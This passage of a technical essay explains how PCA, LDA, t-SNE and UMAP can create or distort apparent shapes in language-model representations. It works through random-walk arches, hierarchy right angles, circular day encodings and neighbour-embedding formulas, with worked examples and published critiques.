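A tie between components is harmless if the picture includes all of them. For example, the two coordinates of a circle tie, but choosing another pair of directions in the same plane only rotates the circle on the page. The tetrahedron is a problem because three components tie and the page can show only two.

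The choice of concepts can also break a tie. If we add "puppy" to the five and give it the same vector as "dog", the direction that separates the dogs from the other animals becomes the first component, with 41% of the variance. Counting dogs twice makes the picture appear to show that the main distinction among animals is between dogs and everything else.

### Arches and loops

PCA can also draw a smooth curve from data that have no meaningful shape. The standard case is a random walk, in which a point repeatedly moves by a random amount unrelated to its earlier moves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied long walks in spaces with far more dimensions than steps, and proved that component k keeps a share of

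6 / (π²k²)

of the variance. That is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. Two components therefore keep 76% of a process with no preferred direction, more than the 60% that they keep of the five concepts. A high share of explained variance is poor evidence that the axes mean anything.

At step t of n, the walk's position along component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n). The point moves steadily from one end of the first component to the other, while along the second it goes out, turns at the halfway point and comes back. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, which looks like an arch. Other pairs give Lissajous curves, the looping paths of a point that swings horizontally at one frequency and vertically at another. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found that it matched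 these predictions very closely.

The points form an arch because of how distances grow in a space with so many dimensions. Each new step is almost perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so the squared distance between two moments grows in proportion to the number of steps between them. The beginning and the end are farthest apart, and the first component sorts the points by time. The second component follows the slowest-changing pattern that is uncorrelated with the first. That pattern puts both ends on one side and the middle on the other, which bends the line into an arch.

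An arch in a plot of the first two principal components is easily mistaken for two behaviours, but a random walk would give the same picture. The residual stream is a running sum, so a plot of one token's activation from layer to layer resembles a walk. The LessWrong forum post *the purposeful drunkard* plots random walks in 5, 25, 100 and 500 dimensions. The walk in 5 dimensions looks random, while the one in 500 appears to move steadily from left to right. The post recalls similar plots of real activations, in which the first component was interpreted as a behaviour that develops with depth and the second as one that peaks in the middle layers.

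Plots of training have the same problem. The blog post *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* describes a 2016 workshop paper that plotted the path of a network's weights during training and found oscillations that were hard to explain. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein later recorded the about 25 million weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier. In the middle of training, its PCA curves strongly resembled those of a random walk. The one clear difference was extra variance along the first component, which points to a steady drift, though the arch would have appeared even without one.

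Smooth signals produce waves for a related reason. Dyer and Kording discuss a 2023 paper by Shinn on "phantom oscillations", which found that PCA extracts wave-like components from signals that merely change smoothly or are shifted copies of one another. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* derives the effect of shifts for recordings of brain cells. If every neuron i follows the same bump z(t), scaled by aᵢ but starting slightly early or late by τᵢ, then its response is approximately

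aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t)

where z′ is the rate at which the bump rises or falls. PCA finds the bump first and then a second component that resembles z′. The second wave looks like another signal, although the neurons carry only one.

Curves can also come from a real order among the data. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) analyses 2005 votes in the United States House of Representatives with a close relative of PCA that starts from distances between points. It shows that horseshoes arise when the data have a hidden order but only short distances carry information. If all pairs of distant members look about equally different, the two ends of the order can't be much farther from each other than from the middle, so the line has to bend. The order along the horseshoe may well be genuine, but the bend doesn't require a second political dimension.

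In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) start from how often words occur near each other. They prove that if this frequency depends only on the distance between the words on some scale, such as time, the vectors of a simple word-embedding model follow waves along each component. Historical years then form Lissajous curves, while months form a closed loop because their order wraps around. The predictions matched both word embeddings and large language models. The years' curve is therefore a real property of the vectors. It has the same mathematical source as the random walk's curve, because in both cases similarity depends on distance along a line.

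When a plot shows an arch, we can ask whether the order along it means anything and whether the second coordinate adds anything to the first. If a parabola predicts the second coordinate from the first, the second axis is no evidence of a separate concept, even if it seems to fit a label such as "middle age" in an arch of ages. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually between the averages for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday. They found that the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly too, which is evidence that the model uses the order.

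A comment under the LessWrong post proposes shuffling the data many times and comparing the eigenvalues before and after. This test would mistake a random walk for structured data, because shuffling destroys the connection between one step and the next, and the first component's share of the variance would drop far below 61%. The comparison needs random data that are as smooth as the real data.

### A few large coordinates

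Variance grows with the square of a coordinate's size, so one large coordinate can dominate a PCA picture. Suppose a layer has 4,096 coordinates, one with a standard deviation of 100 and the rest with a standard deviation of 1. If they vary independently, the large coordinate accounts for 10,000 of the total variance of 14,095, or 71%, and the first component points almost exactly along it.

This can look like a spectrum of concepts, or like two clusters if the coordinate is large for some tokens and small for the rest. A reader who sees mostly animals on the left and mostly tools on the right may label the axis "living or not" when it reflects something else, such as a token's position in the prompt. In the first layer of Gemma-2-2b, Li and colleagues examined the differences between pairs of related words and found that the first component mainly tracked the difference in length between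 the words' last tokens. "Switzerland" was out of place because it is a long word. Colouring the points by length, position and frequency would expose many such cases, as would redrawing the plot without the largest coordinates.

### Projections chosen with labels

Li and colleagues wanted to see past word length to the relations between words, such as the one from a country to its capital. They used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which chooses directions with the help of group labels. PCA ignores labels and looks for the most variance. LDA looks for a direction w along which the groups are far apart compared with the spread inside each group, and so makes this ratio as large as possible:

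(wᵀBw) / (wᵀWw)

B is the covariance matrix of the differences between groups, and W is the covariance matrix of the differences within them. The solutions satisfy Bw = λWw. A direction dominated by word length scores badly if length varies a lot within each group, even if that direction has the most variance. LDA made the clusters of word pairs with the same relation much tighter.

However, LDA looks for directions that make clusters tight, and with enough dimensions it can produce tight clusters from any data. If there are n points in g groups, the variation within groups fills at most n − g dimensions. When the space has more dimensions than that, all members of a group coincide along some directions. The bottom of the ratio is then zero, and the groups shrink to separate dots. For example, suppose 40 random vectors in 1,000 dimensions are each labeled "cat" or "dog" by a coin toss. The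 variation within the two groups fills at most 38 dimensions, which leaves at least 962 that LDA can use to separate them.

The four animals show this on a small scale. Their vectors form no groups, since all the distances between them are equal. But if we label "cat" and "dog" as mammals, the direction (0, ½, ½, −½, −½) separates them perfectly from the other two, with "cat" and "dog" at 0.35 and "fish" and "bird" at −0.35. The direction (0, ½, −½, ½, −½) separates "cat" and "fish" from "dog" and "bird" equally well, and a third direction separates "cat" and "bird" from "dog" and "fish", so we can draw a picture with two clear groups however we pair the animals.

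We can test the projection on held-out examples. We fit the directions on some of the data, apply them unchanged to the rest, and count how many of the new points land with their own group. In the coin-toss example, about half would, the same as guessing. For the animals, we can add "horse", with 0.707 on the shared first axis and 0.707 on a new axis of its own. Its position along the supposed mammal direction is 0, halfway between the groups, so the direction is unrelated to being a mammal.

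Karkada and colleagues show a similar failure for probes that predict a number. They predicted historical years from the components of word vectors, adding components step by step. When there were as many components as training examples, the error on the training years nearly vanished, but the error on new years peaked.

Li and colleagues report no held-out test for their LDA projection, so its tight clusters are weaker evidence than they look. They did run one elsewhere in the article, when testing whether the directions of SAE features predict which features fire together. They trained a classifier on 80% of the features and tested it on the other 20%, and it did far better with real directions than with random ones.

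The fit and the test should also use different words. If "cat" in one sentence helps to choose the projection and "cat" in another sentence tests it, the projection may score well just because it picks up that word. A claim about mammals has to be tested on animals that were not used in the fit. When the data are differences between words, as in Li and colleagues' work, every pair that contains a test word has to be left out of the fit.

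## Shapes seen in projections: parallelograms, hierarchies, circles and surfaces

Researchers noticed regular shapes in word vectors well before they looked inside large language models. The best known is a parallelogram with "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" at its corners. It appears in the vectors of word2vec, a program from 2013 that learns one vector for each word from the words that occur near it. In these vectors,

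king − man + woman ≈ queen

which also means that queen − king ≈ woman − man. The step from a male word to the matching female word is then roughly the same arrow wherever it starts.

### Parallelograms and word length

To test such an analogy, a program calculates king − man + woman and looks for the word with the nearest vector. It usually excludes the three input words, which makes the test much easier to pass. For example, put "man" at (0, 0), "woman" at (1, 0), "king" at (0, 5) and "queen" at (0, 6). The calculation gives (1, 5). The nearest word is "king", at a distance of 1, but the program excludes it. "Queen" comes next, at 1.41, so the analogy counts as solved. Yet the arrow from "man" to "woman" points right and the arrow from "king" to "queen" points up, so the four points don't form a parallelogram. The program found "queen" only because it is close to "king". Tal Linzen criticised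 the scoring of analogies on these grounds in 2016.

Li and colleagues looked for parallelograms and trapezoids by subtracting vectors from one another in pairs and grouping the differences with K-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters. If a model has one direction for "country to capital", then Vienna − Austria and Bern − Switzerland should land in the same cluster. Four words form a parallelogram if the two differences match in both length and direction. If only the directions match, the words form a trapezoid, which has one pair of parallel sides.

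The search among the directions of SAE features found mostly noise, partly because 16,000 features form about 128 million pairs, few of which can represent a nameable relation. Li and colleagues therefore turned to word pairs with known relations, and to activations from an early layer of Gemma-2-2b, where many SAE features correspond to a single token. Even there, most sets of four words were far from forming a parallelogram or a trapezoid.

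They attribute this to distractor features, which are directions unrelated to meaning. The clearest case is word length, which misplaced "Switzerland" in their PCA plot. Suppose the step from a country to its capital is (1, 0) and each extra letter in a word adds 0.2 to the second coordinate. "Vienna" is one letter shorter than "Austria", so their difference is (1, −0.2). "Bern" is seven letters shorter than "Switzerland", so their difference is (1, −1.4). These two differences point 43 degrees apart, even though the relation is the same in both pairs. If we drop the second coordinate, they match.

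LDA made the shapes much clearer by suppressing these distractor directions. But it suppresses every departure from a parallelogram, whatever its cause, so some improvement is guaranteed on the word pairs used to fit it. Li and colleagues could not match some of the distractor directions to any linguistic property, so we can't be sure that all of them were irrelevant. The improvement was also in activations for chosen word pairs, so it doesn't show that SAE features form parallelograms, which the search had set out to find.

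### Right angles between general and specific concepts

A parallelogram suits concepts that come in matched pairs, such as male and female. "Animal" has no such partner, but it is a broader category that includes "mammal". Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, work out where concepts like these should lie. They start by requiring that a vector representing "animal" make animal words more likely in the model's output and change nothing else.

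The argument uses the rows of the unembedding matrix. If x is the final activation and g(y) is the row for token y, then

log( probability of "dog" / probability of "cat" ) = x · (g(dog) − g(cat))

Adding the vector a for "animal" to x changes this quantity by a · (g(dog) − g(cat)). This change must be zero, because adding a should favour animals in general, not dogs over cats. So every animal word must have the same dot product with a. By the same reasoning, all other words must share a single dot product, which we can set to zero by choosing a suitable origin. All animal words then lie equally far along the animal direction, and Park and colleagues use this distance as the length of a.

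The same requirement produces right angles. A push towards animals should not change the odds of mammals against birds, so the vector for "animal" must be perpendicular to the difference mammal − bird. The "animal" vector must also be perpendicular to mammal − animal, so the vector for "mammal" is the "animal" vector plus a perpendicular one.

Whether "animal" is at right angles to cat − animal depends on the lengths of the vectors. In the five-concept example, "animal" was (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and "cat" was (0.707, 0.707, 0, 0, 0). The cosine between "animal" and cat − animal is −0.38, so they are not at right angles. If we stretch "cat" to (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), it still points the same way but now reaches as far along the animal direction as "animal" does. The difference becomes (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the cosine becomes zero.

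Park and colleagues represent a category such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} by the region whose corners are the four concept vectors. This region is a tetrahedron, and the general name for such a shape in any number of dimensions is a polytope.

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B with concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by the relation "is a kind of". They kept every WordNet entry with at least 50 words beneath it in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 nouns and 364 verbs. Before measuring any angles, they whitened the unembedding rows by subtracting the mean and rescaling the space so that the variance was the same in every direction. They then estimated each concept vector from 70% of its words, using a variant of linear discriminant analysis (LDA) that finds a direction with which all those words' vectors have nearly the same dot product. On a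 scale where the theory predicts 1 for members of a category and 0 for other words, the remaining 30% scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the rows so that each word had another word's vector, the held-out words also scored close to 0.

Another test added the difference between two general concepts to the final activation. The table shows how much this changed the log ratio of two words' probabilities, with the standard deviation over pairs of words.

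| Vector added | Shift between words for those two concepts | Shift between words for two narrower concepts |
|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile: −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food: 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player: −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A shift of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. On average, the odds of reptiles against mammals hardly move, but the standard deviation of 1.22 is a factor of 3.4, so the odds for a particular reptile and a particular mammal can change considerably. The right angle therefore holds only loosely for single words, though it holds for the category as a whole. The size of the shift is the product of the added vector with the difference between two rows of the final table, so it doesn't depend on the model's input text. The test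 therefore examines only that table, not the computation that leads up to it.

### What random categories produce

Golechha and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the published code on categories that should have no such structure. They made up five groups of about a hundred unrelated objects each. One group included "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and another included "sandwich", "rainbow" and "monocle". The plots showed the same right angles and polytopes as the plots for animals. Plots made with random numbers in place of the trained unembedding matrix showed them too.

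The number of dimensions partly explains this. Two random vectors in n dimensions have an average cosine of 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√n. Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions, which gives a standard deviation of 0.022, so nearly all random pairs are close to perpendicular. Whitening strengthens the effect because it removes directions that many words share. In a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the tokens perpendicular to one another. Golechha and colleagues argue that any invented hierarchy would then satisfy the theory exactly.

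Their example has six tokens, a to f, with perpendicular vectors of length 1. An invented category, "blegg", contains a, b and c, and its subcategory "lant" contains only a. They represent "blegg" by the sum a + b + c, which doesn't work: the product of "blegg" with lant − blegg is 1 − 3 = −2, not zero. With the mean of the three vectors, which has the length that Park and colleagues' definition requires, the product is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. The objection therefore holds after a small correction. It also holds for categories of any size. If the parent category has N perpendicular tokens and the child has any n of them, then

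parent · child = 1/N and parent · parent = 1/N

so the parent is always perpendicular to child − parent. The right angle appears simply because the child's words are a subset of the parent's, whatever the words mean.

Polytopes are even easier to obtain. Any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron, so four random concepts will form one too. A reader commenting under the article raised a further problem with the plots. Words for mammals help to determine both the animal direction and the mammal direction, so they will land in the positive corner of the plot, and the same holds for any category and subcategory. The reader also noticed that the plotting code seems to remove from the mammal direction the part that lies along the animal direction, which would make the two axes perpendicular by construction.

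In a reply on the forum LessWrong, Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines and pointed to a revised version of the paper with new ones. One baseline replaces the parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosine between parent and child − parent is then far from zero. If child and parent are unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, the cosine is −0.71, because the parent is subtracted in the difference. This answers the simplest form of the objection, since random vectors alone don't reproduce the result and the child's words have to be a subset of the parent's.

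Another baseline shuffles the vectors among the words but keeps the subsets. The right angle remains after shuffling, as the calculation with 1/N predicts. Park and colleagues then estimated every concept from its own random 70% of words, so that the words used for the child were no longer a subset of those used for the parent. The trained vectors still gave cosines close to zero, while the shuffled vectors gave cosines of about −0.2.

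We can also calculate that value for perpendicular tokens, where parent · parent rises to 1/(0.7N) while parent · child stays at 1/N on average. The cosine is −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child, and −0.16 if it has four times as many. Shuffled vectors therefore behave much as perpendicular tokens should, but trained vectors don't, probably because the words in a real category have something in common. An "animal" vector estimated from "dog" and "trout" therefore also fits "cat". The experiment with held-out words had already shown this. The right angle itself adds less information, because the fitting method searches for equal products within a category, and right angles follow from equal products.

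The best evidence of structure comes from siblings, concepts such as "mammal" and "bird" that share a parent. Neither concept's set of words contains the other's, so a subset relation can't explain their similarity. In the trained model, the cosines between concepts follow their closeness in WordNet. Siblings are clearly similar there, but nearly perpendicular after shuffling.

The two sides also disagree about emotions. Golechha and colleagues plotted words for joy against a "sadness" axis and found them spread around zero. They had expected negative values because joy and sadness are opposites, and they concluded that the method makes even opposites look unrelated. Park replied that the plot did not use an estimated vector for "joy". When both vectors were estimated from the same word lists, their cosine was 0.22, about ten times the standard deviation for random vectors. The positive cosine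 fits the theory better than the objection, because two kinds of emotion should share the part that represents emotion in general.

The objection about polytopes stands. In reply, Park relies on a different prediction, that the words of each category should gather at its corner, but concedes that they are somewhat spread out in practice. The finding about right angles also covers only part of the model. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, point out that the method can't handle a concept that takes several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player". They extend the study of hierarchies to the intermediate layers, where Park and colleagues' whitening step doesn't apply.

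### Days on a circle

Some concepts have an order that comes back to its beginning. If the days of the week were positions along a single direction, Sunday would be as far as possible from Monday, although it is the day before. A circle avoids this. We can place day k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Each day is then 0.87 from the next, including Sunday from Monday, and the largest distance between any two days is 1.95. Moving forward two days is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn, whatever the starting day.

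Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for shapes like this in language models. IAIFI, a research institute for artificial intelligence and physics that took part in the study, reports that days of the week are arranged in a circle. The result challenges the assumption that every feature is one direction with a strength. The two coordinates of a circle can't be treated as separate features, because each one limits the other. On a circle of radius 1 centered at zero, if the first coordinate is 1, the second has to be 0.

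According to the web page *feature manifolds*, they started from SAE features, linked those whose directions have a high cosine similarity, removed the weak links, and treated each group that remained connected as a candidate. The page says it is unclear why this found so few concepts with more than one dimension. Bhalla and colleagues suggest a possible reason: the features that make up a curve don't always have similar directions, so grouping by cosine similarity can miss them.

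A plot can show the days of the week in the correct circular order by chance. If we ignore the starting day and the direction of travel, seven points around a centre have 6!/2 = 360 possible orders, so random points have a 1 in 360 chance of showing the days correctly. A model with 32 layers and five principal components per layer has 320 pairs of components to plot. If each plot were an independent random trial, we would expect nearly one correct week among them. A correct circle of months is much less likely to appear by chance, because twelve points have almost 20 million possible orders. A plot of days is convincing if the researchers chose the layer and the components beforehand, or if the same circle appears in many neighbouring layers.

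### Curves with two ends, and surfaces

Age, temperature and length have an order that doesn't come back to the start. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how a model represents one such quantity, the number of characters in a line of text. The model needs this count to start a new line in the right place. Bhalla and colleagues group this result with others in which numbers lie along a line. The line can bend in activation space, but it has a beginning and an end.

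Bhalla and colleagues found several such shapes by applying PCA to the activations that their fill-in prompts produced in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Ages and temperatures formed smooth curves, and days of the week formed a cycle. Colours formed a bowl-shaped surface called a paraboloid. Hue changed around the bowl, from red through the other colours and back to red, and lightness varied too. In all the plots, nearby points had similar meanings.

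PCA bends any smooth series into an arch, so the curve for ages shows that the model keeps them in order, but the bend itself may be an artefact. A closed loop of days or hues is more informative, because this artefact does not bring the two ends together. The steering results are stronger evidence than any of the plots, because a plotting artefact could not change the model's answers. As with days, steering changed the answers smoothly when the model had to name a colour from its numerical code.

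The usual name for these curves and surfaces is manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues call the word "partly convention" and "partly hope", since a mathematical manifold has to meet strict conditions that nobody has verified for real activations. They propose to replace the sum of directions, x = Σ fᵢ dᵢ, with a sum of points:

x = Σ mᵢ

where mᵢ is a point on the manifold of concept i, and only a few concepts are present at a time. If every manifold is a straight ray from the zero point, this is the old formula again. If one of them is a circle, the model can add "Tuesday" to an activation as a point on that circle. For pictures, this means that one dot or one node may be the wrong symbol for a concept such as temperature. An SAE often divides the curve among several features, and a graph would then show temperature as several separate nodes.

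### Shapes that follow from word statistics

A language model learns from text, and the text itself might contain these shapes. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, develop this explanation for hierarchies. They start from a table that compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would by chance:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ( ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ) )

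Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words i and j close together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. The table's entry for the two words is zero if they appear together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they do so more often. Word2vec's vectors are approximately the leading eigenvectors of this table, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. A regular pattern in the table therefore produces a regular shape in the vectors.

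Parallelograms are the simplest case. Suppose that, for each neighbouring word such as "throne", being royal changes the logarithm of how often a word occurs near it by a fixed amount, and being female does the same. The entry for "king" is then a royal part plus a male part, "man" is a non-royal part plus a male part, and "woman" is a non-royal part plus a female part. So king − man + woman leaves the royal part plus the female part, which is the entry for "queen". Nava and Wyart credit this argument to Korchinski and colleagues, and it applies to any attribute that a word either has or lacks. For concepts with a continuous order, they cite Karkada and colleagues' proof about years and months.

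For hierarchies, Nava and Wyart assume that two words co-occur less the more steps separate them in WordNet's tree. Their counts support this, and an exponential curve fits the averages well, with each step multiplying the value by about 0.29. We can see what follows from this with a tree of seven words. "Organism" is at the top, "plant" and "animal" are below it, "flower" and "tree" are under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" are under "animal". If we give every word a value of 1 with itself, the eigenvalues of the table are

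1.77, 1.38, 0.92, 0.92, 0.88, 0.61 and 0.54

The eigenvector for 1.77 has the same sign for all seven words and only distinguishes the levels of the hierarchy. The one for 1.38 gives plants and animals opposite signs. The two eigenvectors tied at 0.92 separate "flower" from "tree" and "bird" from "fish". The leading components therefore divide the hierarchy from coarse to fine. Nava and Wyart prove that the main splits appear in this order for any hierarchy in which every word has two branches and co-occurrence falls with distance. Because of the tie, an axis might place flowers and birds on one side and trees and fish on the other, although nothing in the table connects flowers with birds.

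They tested the prediction on trees of 15 words, sampling up to 5,000 trees for each top word. The leading directions matched the theory much better than after shuffling, both in word2vec's vectors and in the unembedding rows of Gemma 2B. They also repeated Park and colleagues' test for right angles on vectors calculated from the fitted curve alone, without any language model. The cosine between the parent and child − parent was close to zero here too, though not exactly zero.

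Near-right angles are therefore weak evidence that a language model has special machinery for hierarchies, since a rule about how often words occur together is enough to produce them. Nava and Wyart also conclude that usefulness doesn't drive this organisation, but their results don't establish that for large language models. These models are trained to predict text, and an arrangement that mirrors the statistics of the text may well be useful for that. Nava and Wyart's theory also covers only vectors that stay the same in every context. They left out ambiguous words, and they say that extending the theory to the training of transformers remains a challenge.

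Given this result, it is useful to compare a map of the model's activations with a map of word2vec vectors made from ordinary text and drawn in the same way. If both maps show the same circle or tree, the shape could have come from word statistics alone, and only the differences between the maps need further explanation.

### A graph that exists only in the prompt

Some shapes come from the prompt rather than directly from statistics of the training text. In *In-Context Learning of Representations*, Core Francisco Park and colleagues (2025) placed familiar words such as "apple" and "bird" on an invented graph, such as a square grid. They then gave a model prompts that moved at random from each word to one of its neighbours, without ever describing the grid. With enough of this text, PCA plots of the activations stopped following the words' ordinary meanings and showed the grid instead. Bhalla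 and colleagues cite this study and two later ones as evidence that statistics within a prompt can give activations the structure of a graph.

It is tempting to conclude that the model has worked out a map of the whole graph, but a much simpler process could produce a similar picture. Take twelve words on a ring and give them perpendicular vectors of equal length. PCA finds nothing in them, since eleven components tie and any two keep 18% of the variance. Now suppose that the model adds to each word's activation the vector of the word before it. Transformers can easily do this, because their attention layers copy information from earlier tokens. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour on the ring. Averaged over a long prompt, each word's vector becomes

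own vector + ½ (left neighbour + right neighbour)

PCA now places the twelve words evenly around a circle, in the same order as on the ring, although each word received information only from its immediate neighbours. The first two components keep 50% of the variance.

Measurements in the full activation space could distinguish between the two explanations. With copying alone, the cosine similarity is 0.67 for neighbours, 0.17 for words two steps apart and zero for all other pairs. Words on opposite sides of the ring are therefore just as similar as words three steps apart, but in the projection they are 1.4 times as far apart. If the model had learned the whole ring, opposite words should also be farther apart than words three steps apart in the full activation space.

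## Maps that keep neighbours together: t-SNE and UMAP

One PCA picture of the five concepts put "bird" exactly on top of "animal", although the two are 0.765 apart. Neighbour embedding methods are designed to avoid such errors among the closest points, but allow larger errors elsewhere. The two best known are t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008), and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), introduced in *UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018). Pictures in which thousands of coloured dots form islands are usually made with one of these two methods.

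PCA calculates each position with a fixed formula. t-SNE and UMAP start from a rough layout and move the dots in many small steps until closeness on the page matches closeness in the full space as well as possible. The axes of t-SNE and UMAP maps have no meaning, so a dot farther to the right doesn't have more of any property.

### How t-SNE places the points

t-SNE begins by turning distances into affinities, numbers that express how strongly one point counts as a neighbour of another. Seen from point i, the affinity of point j is

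p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over all points except i. The top of the fraction is a bell curve centred on i, and the bottom makes i's affinities add up to 1. The width σᵢ belongs to point i alone.

The squared distance from "cat" is 0.586 to "animal" and 1 to each of "dog", "fish" and "bird". If 2σ² is 1, the bell curve gives 0.557 for "animal" and 0.368 for each of the others. Dividing these four values by their sum, 1.66, gives affinities of about 0.34 for "animal" and 0.22 for each of the others.

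Nobody sets the widths by hand. The user chooses a single number, the perplexity, and the program searches for the width at each point that produces it:

perplexity = 2^H, with H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

Van der Maaten and Hinton describe perplexity as a smooth count of a point's effective neighbours and say it is typically between 5 and 50. The affinities just calculated for "cat" have a perplexity of 3.9, because its four neighbours count almost equally. Lowering the perplexity to 2 shrinks 2σ² to about 0.16, which gives "animal" an affinity of 0.81 and each of the other animals 0.06.

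The affinity from "cat" to "animal" usually differs from the one in the other direction, so t-SNE combines them:

pᵢⱼ = ( p(j|i) + p(i|j) ) / 2n

where n is the number of points. "Animal" is equally far from all four animals and gives each of them 0.25, so with the original width its combined affinity with "cat" is (0.34 + 0.25) / 10 = 0.059. For "cat" and "dog" the value is 0.044. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this formula with outliers in mind. With one width for the whole dataset, a remote point would have almost no affinity with anything, and its place on the map would be nearly arbitrary. The combined formula guarantees every point a total affinity of more than 1/(2n).

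On the page, t-SNE calculates affinities from the positions y with a different curve:

qᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / Σₖₗ wₖₗ, with wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

This curve, a Student t-distribution, falls much more slowly than a bell curve. t-SNE uses it because a flat map has too little room for all the points that are a moderate distance apart in the original data. Doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024, while doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by only four. In t-SNE's predecessor, SNE, many weak attractions pulled these points together in the middle of the map, which Van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. The slower curve spreads them out. A bell curve, exp(−d²), falls to one hundredth of its peak when two dots are 2.1 apart, while t-SNE's curve falls that far only when they are about 10 apart.

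This choice of curve creates much of the white space between islands. *Heavy-Tailed Kernels Reveal a Finer Cluster Structure in T-SNE Visualisations* uses curves that fall even more slowly and finds smaller clusters that the standard map doesn't show. The number of islands therefore also depends on the curve.

To measure how badly the map fits, t-SNE uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log( pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ )

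This measure treats the two kinds of error differently. If two close neighbours have p = 0.1 but are so far apart on the page that q = 0.01, their term is 0.23. If two more distant points have p = 0.01 but are so close on the page that q = 0.1, their term is −0.02. The only penalty for the second error is indirect, because the q's add up to 1 and any affinity given to a false pair is taken from other pairs. A t-SNE map is therefore more likely to show false neighbours than to separate close ones.

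The program reduces C by gradient descent, which means moving every dot a little in the direction that lowers C fastest and repeating this many times. The slope for dot i is

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ) wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ)

*Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) splits this sum into two forces. The part with pᵢⱼ pulls dot i towards its neighbours in the full space, and the part with qᵢⱼ pushes it away from whatever is near it on the page. Programs usually multiply the attraction by a constant, typically 12, for about the first hundred steps. During this phase, called early exaggeration, the dots gather into clumps, which later spread out. The process ends when no small move improves the fit. A different starting layout can produce a different map.

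### How UMAP differs

UMAP also balances attraction against repulsion, but it begins with a graph. It links each point to its k nearest neighbours, where k is the setting n_neighbors, and gives the link from i to j the weight

v(j|i) = exp( −(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ )

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance from i to j, and ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. Subtracting ρᵢ gives the nearest neighbour a weight of 1, however far away it is. The program chooses σᵢ so that the weights from each point add up to log₂ k. For "cat" with four neighbours the total is 2, so its nearest neighbour, "animal", has a weight of 1 and the other three have ⅓ each.

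McInnes and colleagues describe this as giving every point its own ruler, so two points' rulers can give different distances for the same pair. UMAP merges the pair's two weights, a and b, into a + b − ab, the probability that at least one of two independent links exists. The link between "cat" and "dog" then has a weight of ⅓ + ⅓ − 1/9 = 0.56.

The map should reproduce these weights. If v is the merged weight of a pair and w is its closeness on the page, UMAP minimises the cross-entropy

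L = Σ [ v log(v/w) + (1 − v) log( (1 − v) / (1 − w) ) ]

The first term pulls linked points together. The second penalises unlinked points that lie close together, which t-SNE does only indirectly. Calculating this penalty for every pair would be slow on a map with thousands of points, so each time the program pulls a linked pair together, it also pushes away a few other points picked at random.

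UMAP calculates the closeness of two points on the page as w = 1 / (1 + a‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖^(2b)), where yᵢ and yⱼ are their positions. With a = b = 1, this is the curve t-SNE uses. The setting min_dist, roughly the smallest spacing between points, determines a and b. Raising it spreads out points that a low value would pack into tight clumps with empty space around them. A small n_neighbors emphasises fine detail, while a large one links points across wider regions.

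McInnes and colleagues say that UMAP "arguably" preserves more of the large-scale structure than t-SNE. The two methods may differ less than this suggests. *Cluster and then Embed* (Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne, 2025) cites work by Böhm and others, who varied the strength of attraction in t-SNE and obtained a continuous range of maps that included UMAP's. Weaker attraction produced more separate groups, and stronger attraction showed more connections between them. Whether the concepts in a map look like separate groups or one connected whole therefore depends partly on the strength of attraction.

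### Strong and weak clusters with the same map

Suppose we give each of the five concepts an extra axis of its own and set its coordinate there to √50. This adds 100 to every squared distance. Every exponential in the affinity formula is then multiplied by e⁻¹⁰⁰, top and bottom, so the factor cancels. The affinities from "cat" are still 0.34 and 0.22, but its distances are now 10.03 to "animal" and 10.05 to the others. "Animal" was 23% closer to "cat" than "dog" was and is now only 0.2% closer, yet t-SNE treats the two datasets as identical.

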